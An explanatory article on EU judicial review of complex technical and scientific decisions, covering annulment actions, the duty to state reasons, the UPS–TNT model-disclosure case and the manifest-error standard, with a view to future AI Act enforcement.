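# How EU courts review complex technical assessments and precautionary measures, and what that means for AI Act decisions

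## The EU courts and the decisions they review

In judicial review, the two EU courts in Luxembourg check whether the EU's institutions have acted lawfully. The General Court hears challenges from companies and individuals, and the Court of Justice hears appeals from it on points of law. The defendant is often the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can fine companies and block mergers.

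Some of the decisions the EU courts review rest on science, forecasts or technical evaluations that specialists dispute. When an institution must act, there may be no settled answer on whether a substance in animal feed endangers people, or how a merger will affect prices in three years. Judges then have to decide whether the institution was entitled to act on the evidence it had. According to *About the General Court*, a public guide from the Court of Justice of the European Union, members of the General Court must be independent and qualified for high judicial office, but they don't need scientific training. The judges may appoint their own expert, but they have rarely done so in competition cases, as the Commission's competition department acknowledged in *The standard of review by courts in competition cases* (2019), a European Union paper for the OECD. The department cited only two examples,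 on dyestuffs and wood pulp. The judges mostly rely on the studies that the two sides submit.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose AI models, including the most capable ones, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Experts disagree about what those models can do and how dangerous they are, so if a company challenges an enforcement decision, the judges will have to review it despite that disagreement.

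### Bringing an action for annulment

The action for annulment, governed by Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), is the direct route to a judgment (EUR-Lex, *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, 2012). It allows the courts to review acts that produce legal effects for people outside the institution, but not recommendations or opinions. The form of the act does not matter. According to the Commission's competition department, an act can be challenged if it distinctly changes the applicant's legal position. For instance, judges have refused to review letters and emails in which the Commission merely told a third party how it interpreted a company's merger commitments.

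A company under investigation therefore usually has to wait for the final decision before it can sue. It cannot challenge the opening of proceedings or the statement of objections (the document in which the Commission sets out its charges), because the court would then be ruling on questions that the Commission had not yet answered. It can raise any defects in those steps when it challenges the final decision. However, a company can immediately challenge a decision that closes a separate procedure and binds the company in its own right. The European Union's 2019 paper gives the example of a ruling that a company's documents are not confidential. Immediate review makes sense there, since a later judgment could not undo the publication of a trade secret.

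The applicant must then base its complaint on one of four grounds. The first is lack of competence, where the institution had no legal power to take the decision. The second is infringement of an essential procedural requirement. Mertel (2023) gives a breach of the right to be heard and a missing statement of reasons as examples in a set of lecture slides, *Direct Actions before the General Court*. The third ground, infringement of the Treaties or of any rule of law relating to their application, is by far the widest. The fourth, misuse of powers, covers a measure that an institution took mainly for a purpose other than the one it stated.

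None of the four grounds of review mentions mistakes of fact, which matter most in scientific disputes, but the courts review the facts anyway. In *Judicial Review in European Competition Law*, José Carlos Laguna de Paz, a professor of administrative law at the University of Valladolid, regards it as evident that a review of legality has to cover the facts behind a decision and the institution's appraisal of them, because facts, law and economic judgment are hard to separate. He objects to calling this kind of review "light" for the same reason.

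The applicant's arguments largely determine what the court reviews. A company sets out its pleas in its application and cannot add new ones later, and the judges do not reopen the whole file on their own initiative. They must, however, raise a few matters of public policy, such as a failure to state reasons, even if nobody has pleaded them. The rules on evidence are less strict than those on pleas. The General Court can consider material that the company never showed the Commission, and even material that postdates the decision, if it bears on whether the decision was lawful.

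### Who may sue, and how fast

Member States, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission can bring an action without showing any stake in the outcome. Everyone else must be in one of three situations. The simplest is being the addressee of the act, such as a company the Commission has fined. The second is that the act is of "direct and individual concern" to them. This phrase has a narrow meaning, since the act must affect their legal situation because of characteristics that set them apart from all other people. The third is that the act is a "regulatory act" that affects them directly and needs no further implementing measure.

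That third route is the newest. Kucko (2017), in *Status of Natural or Legal Persons*, traces it to the Lisbon Treaty, whose drafters wanted to relax conditions that private parties had found exceedingly difficult to meet. They left its terms undefined, and the Court of Justice needed several judgments to settle them. Legislative acts remained subject to the older, harder test. The competition department describes standing as broad, which is reasonable in its own field, where people other than the merging companies can challenge a merger decision. The two accounts differ because they concern different kinds of challenge. The addressee of a decision has no difficulty establishing standing in any field, but someone who objects to a general rule, or to the Commission's leniency towards another company, may lack it.

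Private applicants also need an interest in winning. Mertel explains that annulment must bring the applicant an advantage, and that the court can close the case by order if that advantage disappears while the case is running.

An applicant has two months to challenge an act, counted from its publication or its notification to the applicant or, if there was neither, from the day the applicant learned of it. The General Court's rules add ten days for distance. In a judgment reproduced by Lexploria, a legal research service, the institution notified its decision on 19 September 2016 and the period expired at midnight on 29 November. Two months is a short time for a company that has to commission scientific evidence against a decision of several hundred pages, especially as it must settle its pleas at the start.

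Three judges hear most cases, and a case takes about 20 months on average. In the meantime, the contested decision counts as valid and enforceable unless the court suspends it. The loser can appeal to the Court of Justice within two months, but the European Parliament's *Competences of the Court of Justice of the European Union* notes that an appeal does not suspend anything either. Parties appeal around a quarter of the General Court's decisions and win about a quarter of those appeals, so roughly 6% of its decisions are successfully appealed. An appeal cannot reopen how the General Court established and evaluated the facts, so in practice a company has one chance to argue a scientific case.

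### What annulment does

If the action succeeds, the court declares the act void under Article 264 TFEU. The act is then treated as if it had never existed, except for any effects the court considers it necessary to preserve. The applicant may not have won for good, because Article 266 requires the institution to take the measures needed to comply with the judgment, and these often include making a new decision.

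The court will not write the new decision itself. In *Understanding the limits of judicial review in European competition law*, Laguna de Paz (2013) explains that the Treaties make the Commission responsible for enforcing competition law and the judges responsible for reviewing legality. In France, he reports, a court of appeal that strikes down a competition authority's decision has to replace it with its own, to end the dispute. Some scholars would like the EU courts to have a similar power. Laguna de Paz accepts this only where the file already holds enough evidence and the law leaves no room for discretion, which would exclude most disputes about contested science.

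The Commission's options after an annulment depend on why the court annulled the decision. If the Commission failed to hear the company or explain its decision, it can do so and reach the same result. If its evidence did not support its conclusion, it needs better evidence or a narrower conclusion.

The Commission can replace a decision that the courts have partly annulled, as it did in its long dispute with Intel, described in the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Microprocessors market* (2025). In 2009 the Commission fined the chip maker €1.06 billion for trying to shut its competitor AMD out of the market. The General Court dismissed Intel's challenge in 2014, the Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017, and in 2022 the General Court annulled a substantial part of the decision because the Commission had not sufficiently established some of the conduct. In September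 2023 the Commission took a new decision, confined to the conduct that had survived, with a fine of about €376 million. Intel challenged that decision too. In December 2025, sixteen years after the first decision, the General Court upheld the new one and held that the Commission did not need to prove the surviving conduct again.

### Attacking the rule behind the decision

Sometimes a decision correctly applies a rule that may itself be unlawful. By the time the rule affects a company, the two-month limit for challenging it has usually passed, and the company may never have had standing to challenge it directly. Article 277 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) therefore allows a plea of illegality. Any party to a case in which an act of general application is at issue may argue, on the same four grounds, that the act is inapplicable,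 even though the time limit has expired.

Suppose the Commission adopts a regulation with a technical threshold, and three years later takes a decision against a manufacturer because its product exceeds that threshold. The manufacturer can bring an action for annulment of the decision and use Article 277 to argue in that action that the threshold itself was unlawful. If the judges agree, they disregard the regulation and the decision loses its legal basis. The regulation remains in force, because a successful plea makes it inapplicable only in that case and does not annul it. The manufacturer can raise this plea only in a case that is already under way, so it must have challenged the decision in time.

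### Fines

The courts do not remake the decisions they review, except for fines. Article 261 of the TFEU, in EUR-Lex's 2016 text, allows EU regulations to give the courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over the penalties for which those regulations provide. The courts have this power only where a regulation grants it. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, has a typical clause, reproduced in Prighter's *Review by the Court of Justice*, that lets the court cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Laguna de Paz traces the two kinds of review to French administrative law, in which one action tests legality and another lets the judge decide the matter in full.

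According to the European Union's 2019 paper, the courts' "unlimited" jurisdiction over fines covers only the amount, so the finding of an infringement remains subject to ordinary legality review. Some lawyers have argued for a wider reading, saying that nobody can sensibly reset a fine without examining the reasoning behind it, but the case law has not followed them. The paper also places the assessment of the infringement's gravity and duration outside this power. That limit looks doubtful after the second Intel judgment, in which the General Court found the decision lawful but still cut the fine to about €237 million. The court considered that amount a better reflection of gravity and duration because the restrictions had concerned relatively few computers and a 12-month gap had separated some of them.

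The judges do use their power to change fines. A memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *EU Court Reduces Intel's Fine for Naked Restrictions in CPU Market*, lists a €200 million cut to Google's €4.3 billion Android fine in 2022 and a cut to Credit Suisse's fine from €83.2 million to €29 million in 2025. It also cites 2017 research in which almost a quarter of competition appeals to the General Court led to a lower fine. Full annulment is rarer. A company with a weak case against the infringement finding may therefore still have a good financial reason to sue, although the court could raise the fine.

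### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a school gives a pupil zero for an essay because it believes she copied it, and her parents complain to an appeal panel. The burden of proof determines whether the school must show that she copied or she must show that she did not. The standard of proof determines how sure the school had to be before it acted, such as whether it was enough that she had probably copied or whether it needed near certainty. The standard of review determines how closely the panel examines the school's decision. The panel might read both essays and make up its own mind, or it might only check that the school followed its rules, compared the right essays and reached a conclusion that a sensible teacher could reach.

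How sure the school must be and how closely the panel checks its decision can vary independently. Requiring the school to be nearly certain gives the pupil little protection if the panel barely looks at what the school did. A panel that rereads every line may still uphold the zero if the school only had to show that it was probably right.

In EU competition law the Commission bears the burden of proving an infringement. The European Union's *The Standard and the Burden of Proof in Competition Law Cases* (2024), a paper for the OECD, adds that the duty to produce evidence can move back and forth between the parties during a case while the legal burden stays where it is. If a school accused a pupil of copying and the two essays matched word for word, the pupil would have to explain the match, but the school would still lose if the panel were undecided.

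The standard of proof depends on what the Commission is trying to prove. In 2019 its competition department described the standard for infringements as "firm conviction" and maintained that this amounts to a balance of probabilities, a reading that favours the department because it has to meet the standard. The standard for forecasts is different because nobody can observe the future. According to Jones Day's *ECJ Antitrust Ruling Not Likely to Jumpstart EC Deal Challenges* (2023), the Court of Justice held that year that, to block a merger, the Commission must show that serious harm to competition is more likely than not. The law firm stressed that the Court had chosen the lower standard the Commission wanted but still made heavy demands on the evidence.

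The courts review law and facts in full. They allow the Commission some latitude only on policy choices and complex assessments, where they look for a manifest error.

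## The duty to state reasons and the right to good administration

EU courts give the Commission much more latitude in what it concludes from a complex assessment than in how it reaches that conclusion. Judges check for themselves whether the Commission explained its decision, let the company respond to the evidence and examined the file carefully. A company can therefore win a case about disputed science without proving that the Commission got the science wrong.

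Most of these duties rest on two provisions. Article 296 TFEU requires every EU legal act to state its reasons, and Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to good administration. The duty to state reasons is much older. It was in Article 190 and then Article 253 of earlier treaties, so older judgments cite those numbers.

### What a statement of reasons has to contain

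The standard definition of the duty to state reasons appears in the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Chambre syndicale nationale* (1998), known as Sytraval. In 1987 the French post office moved its transport of cash and valuables into a new company, Sécuripost, and seconded more than 220 officials to it. Rival carriers complained to the Commission in 1989 that France was giving Sécuripost State aid, meaning public support that favours particular companies and distorts competition. They cited the seconded staff, the premises, vehicle upkeep and a cheap loan of 15 million francs. On 31 December 1993 the Commission told them it had found no aid and was closing the file.

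The Court of Justice held that a statement of reasons must suit the act and disclose the institution's reasoning "in a clear and unequivocal fashion", so that the people concerned can learn why it acted and the court can review the decision. The detail required depends on the content of the act, the kind of reasons given and the interest of the addressee and others directly affected in receiving an explanation. The institution does not have to discuss every fact and legal point, because the court reads the text together with its context and the rules governing the subject. A few lines may therefore be enough for a company that has argued the point with the Commission for two years, even if an outsider could not understand them.

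The Commission had to explain adequately to the rival carriers why their facts and arguments had failed to show State aid, though it could pass over points that were manifestly irrelevant or plainly secondary. The General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, had gone further, requiring the Commission to debate its findings with complainants in some cases and to examine objections that they would certainly have raised if they had seen its evidence. The Court of Justice rejected both requirements because the Commission does not have to put itself in a complainant's position. But the Commission must examine a complaint diligently and impartially, which may mean looking into matters that the complainant never mentioned.

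### Clear reasons can still be wrong

In its appeal, the Commission accused the General Court of reviewing the substance of the decision under the guise of reviewing its reasons. The European Court of Justice largely agreed. The General Court had said, for instance, that the Commission should have compared Sécuripost's rent with what its competitors paid for similar premises, and the interest on its loan with the market rate. Those are complaints about a poor investigation, which belong under manifest error. If the Commission had falsely stated that Sécuripost paid the same rent as its competitors, the decision would have been wrong even though its reasons were clear.

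An incorrect assessment falls under a different ground of annulment from inadequate reasons, and the judges can examine it only if the applicant has pleaded it.

The Commission still lost the case, because its decision failed to give adequate reasons on two points. The decision did not address the carriers' complaint that the post office would take its officials back if Sécuripost had to cut jobs, which spared the company redundancy payments. The carriers had also complained that Sécuripost paid no unemployment contributions for those officials. The Commission replied that none were due because officials have guaranteed employment, but it did not explain why this saving was not State aid. The Court of Justice found these deficiencies enough on their own to justify annulment and dismissed the Commission's appeal.

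The boundary between inadequate reasons and an error of assessment is not always as clear as the Court suggested. When the explanation is very thin, the court may be unable to tell whether the decision contains such an error. It will then tend to annul for inadequate reasons, which also spares it from ruling on the technical dispute. That may suit both a cautious court and an applicant with a weak case on the merits.

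### When a short explanation is not enough

A decision that follows a well-established line can refer to earlier decisions and say little more, but one that goes appreciably further needs a fuller explanation. The European Court of Justice's *Elf Aquitaine SA v European Commission* (2011) shows how important this can be. In 2005 the Commission fined the French oil group Elf Aquitaine and its subsidiary Atofina €45 million, jointly, for Atofina's part in a chemicals cartel. Because Elf Aquitaine owned 98% of Atofina, the Commission presumed that it controlled Atofina's conduct on the market and held it liable.

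A company can rebut such a presumption. Elf Aquitaine argued that it was a pure holding company, that Atofina signed contracts without its approval and had its own finances, and that outsiders saw the two as distinct. It supported some of this with documents. The Commission dealt with most of these points in a single paragraph, saying that the arguments were unsupported and the documents gave only general background. In an earlier cartel case, the Commission had not fined the parent for Atofina's conduct, although the links between the two companies looked the same.

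The General Court found the explanation brief but sufficient. The Court of Justice disagreed and called the paragraph a repetitive series of "bald assertions and denials". It was very difficult to tell whether the Commission had weighed the evidence and found it unconvincing, or whether it thought that a 98% shareholding settled the matter whatever the evidence. A rebuttable presumption becomes impossible to rebut in practice if the Commission never explains why a company's rebuttal failed. The Court annulled the decision as far as it concerned Elf Aquitaine, without deciding whether the group had in fact controlled its subsidiary.

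During the court case the Commission explained that it had changed its approach to parent companies around 2002 or 2003, but it could not point to any decision or other document that had revealed the change. In any event, an institution must, in principle, give its reasons when it notifies the decision, and it cannot make up for missing reasons by explaining itself in court later. The addressee needs the reasons to decide whether to sue, and it has only two months to do so. An institution that departs from the opinion of its scientific advisers must also explain why.

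In May 2025, the General Court took a similar view of unexplained denials in a case on access to documents. A New York Times journalist had asked the Commission for text messages between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the chief executive of Pfizer, and the Commission answered that it held none. The Court annulled that answer and held that the Commission had to give a credible explanation of why it could not find the messages, including what searches it had made and whether someone had deleted them. Institutions that keep poor records will find it harder to give such an explanation, whatever the quality of the decision itself.

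### What Article 41 adds

Article 41 of the Charter, binding since 2009, makes the duty to give reasons part of the right to good administration. Everyone has the right to have the EU's institutions handle their affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. This includes the right to be heard before an institution takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely, and the right to see their own file, subject to confidentiality and to professional and business secrecy. The Article also obliges the EU to compensate people for damage its institutions cause.

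Most of this codifies what the courts had already developed case by case. It overlaps with the rights of the defence, the older term for what a person can demand in proceedings that may go against them. *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 25 July 2018* describes those rights as an expression of the right to good administration. An Advocate General is a member of the Court of Justice who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide.

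A company under investigation can rely on its rights in full, including the right to be heard, only once it has the statement of objections. The Commission had been investigating the chemicals cartel for more than four years when it first told Elf Aquitaine, in 2004, that the company might be liable, and the European Court of Justice accepted this. The Commission does not have to warn companies routinely before the statement of objections, because a warning could compromise the inquiry, but it must avoid irreparably harming their rights in the meantime.

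Under the merger rules, companies can ask for access to the Commission's file once they have received its objections, so that they can prepare their defence. This access excludes confidential information and the Commission's internal documents. These exceptions cause most of the problems in technical cases, because the Commission may be tempted to class its own calculations as internal and its suppliers' data as confidential.

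Article 41 does not use the phrase "duty of care", but the courts link the duty to the article's requirement of impartial and fair handling. The duty is older than the Charter, and its classic statement comes from a dispute over a microscope.

### The Munich microscope

Between 1979 and 1981 the Technical University of Munich imported a scanning electron microscope made by a Tokyo company, for research in chemistry, biology and geology. Under an international agreement, scientific instruments for non-commercial use entered the Community free of customs duty unless someone in the Community made an instrument of equivalent scientific value. The customs office first let the microscope in free of duty, but in 1982 it demanded DM 31,110 in duty and DM 3,746 in import turnover tax. In 1983 the Commission sided with the customs office, deciding that a Philips instrument was equivalent.

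The university sued in Germany, and the country's highest tax court asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision was valid. National courts can refer such questions to the Court, so the Court can declare a decision invalid even if no one has brought an action for annulment. In earlier customs cases, the Court had reviewed technical comparisons of this sort only for manifest error or misuse of power, and the German judges doubted that this gave importers enough legal protection.

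In *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), the European Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission needs a power of appraisal when it makes complex technical evaluations, but held that respect for procedural guarantees is then "of even more fundamental importance". The institution must carefully and impartially examine all the relevant aspects of the individual case (the duty of care), and the person concerned has a right to be heard and to an adequately reasoned decision. The Court reasoned that judges cannot redo the technical comparison, so they can only verify whether the factual and legal conditions for it were met, and that even this requires a proper procedure.

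The Commission had met none of the requirements in its decision on the microscope. It had adopted the view of a group of experts, and it admitted that it always did so because it had no other information about the instruments. Neither the minutes nor the hearing showed that the experts knew anything about chemistry, biology or the earth sciences, or that they had consulted anyone who did. The Commission had therefore not examined the case carefully.

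The university also had no chance to address the experts or comment on their recommendation, although the importer knows best what its research requires of an instrument. The decision merely repeated the wording of an earlier one and contained too little scientific explanation for the university to tell whether the Commission had made a mistake.

The Court declared the decision invalid without comparing the two microscopes. The Philips model may have been just as good, but judges without scientific training could not easily have settled that. They could, however, read the minutes and see who had attended the meeting. This makes procedural review attractive in technical disputes. Its weakness is that an institution that assembles the right experts, hears everyone and writes a careful decision may still reach a bad conclusion.

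### A merger ban and an undisclosed model

United Parcel Service (UPS) notified the Commission in June 2012 that it wanted to buy its Dutch competitor TNT Express. The two were among only four companies in the world that ran fully integrated delivery networks, along with DHL and FedEx. The Commission sent its statement of objections on 19 October 2012 and banned the deal on 30 January 2013. According to a 2019 press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice confirms that the Commission’s decision prohibiting the acquisition*, the decisive factor was an econometric analysis that showed a risk of higher prices in most of the markets concerned.

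That analysis used a price-concentration model, which estimates from data how prices vary with the number and size of competitors in a market and then predicts how a merger would change them. UPS and the Commission argued over the model for months. UPS submitted five studies, the last on 16 November 2012. The Commission finalized the model on 21 November and did not send the final version to UPS.

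In *United Parcel Service v Commission* (2017), the General Court identified the change in the Commission's model as the use of different variables at its two stages. At the first, the Commission estimated how the loss of a competitor affects prices, using a discrete variable, which sorts levels of concentration into bands. At the second, it predicted the effect of this merger using a continuous variable, which registers every small change. The Commission and UPS had repeatedly discussed the discrete variable, but nothing in the file showed that they had discussed using different variables at the two stages. UPS argued that this mixture went against standard economic practice, and that it captured only price changes within each band and missed the jump from one band to the next. UPS also could not reproduce the Commission's results.

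The Commission argued that the final model differed only marginally from the versions UPS had seen. It pointed out that a final decision need not copy the statement of objections, and that UPS had sent its last study late in a procedure with tight deadlines. On appeal, it also argued that a model is only a tool for assessing a merger, or an internal document, so nobody has a right to comment on it.

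The General Court acknowledged the many similarities between the versions of the model but did not regard the changes as negligible. The Commission had time to send UPS at least the essential elements, because it had settled the model more than two months before the ban. It had even sent UPS a letter of facts, the usual way of informing a company of new evidence, on 21 December. The court annulled the entire ban and did not rule on whether the model was sound.

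Kokott rejected the Commission's arguments on appeal. She considered it irrelevant whether a model counts as a tool or as evidence, because a company must be able to comment on everything the authority intends to rely on. She also considered it irrelevant whether the model helped or hurt UPS, since a company decides for itself what is useful for its defence. In her view, the Commission had to offer UPS the model without being asked. On the deadline argument, the National Law Review quotes her view that an authority which chooses to do complex economic analysis has a responsibility to do it quickly enough to fit the timetable.

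In January 2019 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal. It held that once the Commission has sent its objections, it may not change the substance of a model on which it intends to base them without telling the companies and letting them comment. The Court linked this rule to Article 41 and to the quality of decisions. A model's method must be as objective as possible to avoid prejudging the result, and disclosing the choices behind it helps to make the procedure fair.

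UPS had put its technical comparison of the models in an annex, and the Commission argued that the General Court should therefore ignore it. The court disagreed because UPS had set out the essential argument in the application itself and used the annex only for the details. A company that makes its scientific argument only in an attached expert report risks having the court disregard it.

### When a failure to disclose leads to annulment

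The procedural breach did not automatically invalidate the ban. UPS also had to show that the breach could have affected its defence, but it did not have to prove that the Commission would have decided differently. It only had to show "even a slight chance" of a better defence if the Commission had disclosed the model. The General Court took this test from a 2011 judgment concerning the chemicals group Solvay, and the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed it for econometric models.

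UPS met the test easily because of what had already happened in the procedure. The Commission had provisionally objected to the merger in 29 countries, based on the model's early results. Later results showed smaller price increases and helped cut the number to 15. The Commission acknowledged that UPS had raised technical problems with the model and proposed solutions. UPS had already influenced the model so much that it might well have done so again if it had seen the last version.

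The General Court should have answered more fully the Commission's argument that it would have found harm to competition in Denmark and the Netherlands even without the model. The Court replied that the model's results could have outweighed the other evidence "at least as regards certain States", but still annulled the whole decision. Harm in two countries could still have stopped the merger. But UPS made three rounds of commitments to win approval, and it would presumably have found it easier to resolve competition problems in two countries than in fifteen.

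The Court of Justice defended the low threshold by arguing that a stricter test would give the Commission less reason to be open about its models and would make later judicial review less effective. A simpler justification is that, to decide whether the outcome would have changed, judges would have to rerun the analysis with the comments UPS never had the chance to make. They leave that kind of analysis to the Commission.

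A company that complains of inadequate reasons has it easier still, since in Sytraval the deficiencies justified annulment by themselves.

### When the inputs are secret

In a hypothetical case, the Commission restricts an industrial solvent because a computer model predicts that workers are inhaling too much of it. The model uses records of solvent use that the manufacturer's customers and competitors supplied in confidence, and the manufacturer's consultants cannot reproduce the prediction. The judgments discussed here resolve much of this case, though none involves exactly these facts.

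The manufacturer is entitled to the Commission's model, including its equations, variables and assumptions. These are the Commission's own work, and after the UPS case it cannot withhold them as internal. It must also disclose any later substantive changes to the model, and it cannot withhold the method because some inputs are secret.

The decision must then explain why the Commission trusted the prediction. After the microscope case, merely stating that the model predicted excessive exposure would probably fail, because it would give no scientific reasoning that anyone could check. The Commission can usually explain how it chose and tested the data without revealing a competitor's figures, for example by giving ranges.

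The records are harder for the manufacturer to obtain, because Article 41 makes access to the file subject to business secrecy. The usual compromise is a data room, where a company's outside advisers can examine confidential material that the company itself may not see. The Commission used one in the UPS case, letting UPS's external lawyers read confidential extracts from documents supplied by FedEx on two days in October 2012. A similar arrangement could let outside scientists run the solvent model on the real records and report whether the prediction holds.

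A manufacturer that wants another company's confidential documents has to ask for them. UPS complained that it had not received some of FedEx's confidential documents, and the General Court found no infringement. The European Court of Justice's *United Parcel Service v Commission* (2023) recounts that UPS's appeal challenged the finding that it had failed to make the necessary requests to the hearing officer, the official who settles procedural disputes between companies and the Commission's investigators. The Commission therefore has to disclose its own analysis without being asked, but a company should request another company's confidential documents in writing and keep a copy of the request.

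Some data may be too sensitive even for a data room. Kokott's principle, that a company must be able to comment on everything the authority relies on, suggests that the Commission should then find other evidence, while the confidentiality exception suggests that it could still rely on the data. The judges would probably ask whether the manufacturer had at least the essential elements of the model, and whether seeing the missing records would have given it a slight chance of a better defence. If the prediction depends heavily on those records, the manufacturer should be able to show that chance, and the Commission would be unwise to base the whole restriction on them. Tests of AI models can raise a similar problem, because a test question loses much of its value once the developer has seen it.

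### What a procedural victory is worth

Critics of procedural annulment object that it only delays the result, since the Commission can repair its procedure and decide the same way again. Years pass, both sides pay their lawyers, and the companies behind a harmful merger or product may benefit from the delay.

The outcome was worse for UPS, because there was no longer a deal to re-examine. On 14 January 2013, after learning that the Commission would ban its bid for TNT, UPS announced that it would drop the deal. The General Court refused its request for an expedited procedure. FedEx, which supported the Commission in court, made its own offer for TNT in April 2015 and received the Commission's approval in January 2016. The General Court annulled the ban on UPS's bid fourteen months later. The Merger Regulation requires the Commission to re-examine a merger after an annulment, but by then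 FedEx owned TNT.

UPS then claimed €1.742 billion in damages, mostly for the cost savings it had expected from the merger. The General Court accepted that the failure to disclose the model was a sufficiently serious breach to make the EU liable in principle, but it dismissed the claim in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in December 2023. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Termination of the UPS-TNT merger agreement* (2023) gives the main reasons. UPS owed TNT a €200 million termination fee under a contract it had signed freely, and it broke the causal link between the breach and its lost profit by abandoning the deal as soon as the ban was announced. The General Court also could not conclude that the breach had a decisive impact on the outcome of the merger procedure.

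A company can have a decision annulled by showing a slight chance that it could have defended itself better, but that is far from enough to win compensation. UPS argued that the law barred it from completing a prohibited merger, and that no company can keep submitting the same deal in the hope of approval. The European Court of Justice treated the abandonment of the deal as a question of fact that the General Court had already settled. It is hard to see how UPS could have preserved the causal link without holding an offer open for four years.

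Still, the objection depends on the second decision matching the first, and the UPS case gives reason to doubt that it will. The Commission's list of problem countries shrank from 29 to 15 during the procedure, partly because UPS could criticise the model. A hearing may change nothing, but nobody can know that in advance. A re-examination also considers new facts. The Merger Regulation requires the Commission to assess the deal in the light of current market conditions, and the evidence in a scientific file will usually have changed as well.

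The other reply is that an authority that expects to lose a ban over an undisclosed spreadsheet has a strong reason to disclose the next one. *EU court confirms the need for transparency and full disclosure* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2019) argued that the Commission should keep using economic models but properly protect the rights of the defence. It also noted that the Court was concerned with the credibility of the whole enforcement system as well as the companies' own rights. The effect on future cases is a good reason to keep the rule, though it does little for the company whose case establishes it.

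How much an applicant gains depends largely on whether what it was fighting for still exists when the case ends. The Munich university was disputing a customs bill of under DM 35,000, which mattered as much in 1991 as in 1982. A company that pays a fine can get its money back if it wins. A company that would lose a takeover, or have to withdraw a product from a fast-moving market, needs the court to suspend the decision at the start.

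## Complex assessments and the manifest-error standard

When the Commission's conclusion rests on a complex economic, technical or scientific assessment, EU judges check that assessment only for manifest error and do not substitute their own. The current Treaties do not require this restraint. Judges developed the rule in competition cases and later extended it to medicines, software and chemicals.

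### From coal and steel to a sauce business

Kalintiri (2016), in *What's in a Name*, traces the manifest-error standard to the 1951 treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU. That treaty barred the Court from examining how the Community's executive had evaluated the economic situation, unless the executive had misused its powers or manifestly failed to observe the treaty. The 1957 Treaty of Rome kept the four grounds of annulment but dropped this restriction, and no later treaty has restored it.

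The Court again limited its own review in Consten and Grundig (1966). Grundig, a German maker of radios and televisions, had made Consten its only distributor in France and kept other importers out. The Commission refused to exempt the agreement from the ban on anti-competitive agreements. The Court reasoned that such decisions involve complex economic evaluations, so judges should examine only the relevance of the facts and the legal consequences the Commission drew from them.

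Remia (1985) gave the rule its modern form. The Dutch food group Nutricia had sold its sauce business, Remia, and promised not to compete with it for ten years. The Commission accepted that the buyer of a business needs some protection from the seller, but allowed only four years in this case. The companies sued and lost. The Court said it normally reviews in full whether an agreement breaks the competition rules, but working out how long a buyer needs protection is a complex economic matter. On that question it would check only whether the Commission had followed the procedure, given adequate reasons, stated the facts accurately and avoided any manifest error or misuse of powers.

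Most of that list involves no deference because, as Kalintiri points out, the courts review procedure, reasons and facts in full anyway. The deference comes from the "manifest error" standard, a term from French administrative law.

### Medicines and software

The Court of Justice applied the same restraint to medical science in Upjohn (1999). The British licensing authority had withdrawn Upjohn's sleeping pill Halcion because of doubts about its safety, and an English court asked whether EU law required national judges to be able to reassess the scientific evidence themselves. The Court said it did not, since the EU courts do not do so either. When an authority makes complex assessments, the EU courts check only that it got the facts and the law right and did not commit a manifest error, misuse its powers or clearly exceed its discretion. The Court added that EU law did not oblige national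 judges to consider scientific findings that emerged after the decision, so a manufacturer could lose its case even if later research supported it.

In 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million, partly for refusing to give rival makers of server software the information their products needed to work smoothly with Windows. How much information they needed was a software engineering question. In its 2007 Microsoft judgment, the General Court cited Upjohn and held that it reviews complex technical appraisals in the same limited way as economic ones, but that judges must still examine how the Commission interpreted technical data. According to Kalintiri, the judgment confirmed that the test of the evidence from Tetra Laval, a merger case, also applies when the Commission finds an infringement. The General Court examined the engineering dispute at length and upheld the Commission on all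 the main points.

### Which questions fall under the standard

A single decision usually raises some questions that the court reviews in full and others that it reviews only for manifest error. Full review covers what the law means, whether the facts are accurate, whether the Commission followed the procedure and whether it misused its powers. If the Commission bans a pesticide after a study on honeybees, for example, the court can decide for itself what "harm" means in the regulation, whether the study covered 400 hives and whether the manufacturer had a chance to comment. It applies the manifest-error standard to the Commission's conclusion, inferred from the honeybee data, that the pesticide endangers wild bees.

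A large case file does not make an assessment complex. In Holcim, a dispute that grew out of a cement cartel, the General Court acknowledged that the facts were particularly complex but still treated the question of whether the companies had broken the law as a simple application of the law. Scholars disagree about what makes an assessment complex. Jaeger would reserve the label for assessments that involve a value judgment about economic policy and have the courts review all others in full. Kalintiri argues that an assessment can be complex without any choice between public goals, simply because it depends on many factors whose interaction is hard to follow.

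The courts apply the label "complex" widely. They have used it for defining a market, finding that a company dominates it, and weighing an agreement's harm against its benefits. They usually assume the complexity, but Kalintiri thinks they should establish it case by case, because decades of practice have made some of these assessments fairly routine. The more widely the courts apply the label, the more latitude the Commission gets.

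### Three meanings of "manifest"

The General Court has given "manifest error" three meanings. In RJB Mining (2001), a case under the old coal and steel treaty, it adopted the everyday meaning of an obvious error. In Ufex (2007), which concerned French express couriers, it made the test the seriousness of the error, and said that an error is not manifest if it could not have had a decisive effect on the outcome. In AIUFFASS (1996), textile associations challenged the Commission's approval of British State aid for a factory in Northern Ireland. The Court held that the applicants' evidence must be enough to make the factual assessments in the decision implausible.

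Whether an error is easy to spot is a poor test of whether it is manifest. Suppose the Commission blocks a merger because it expects prices to rise by 6%, but a spreadsheet formula counted some sales twice, and without the double counting the predicted rise is 0.5%. Nobody could have spotted the mistake by reading the decision, but the prediction cannot support the ban. A wrong founding year for one of the companies would be easy to spot but would not affect the outcome.

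The other two meanings work together. To justify annulment, a finding must be implausible (AIUFFASS) and must matter enough to the decision (Ufex). A doubtful finding does not justify annulment if it remains plausible, even on the central issue. Applicants therefore gain little from an expert who would have reached a different conclusion. They have to show that the Commission's conclusion is not credible on the evidence.

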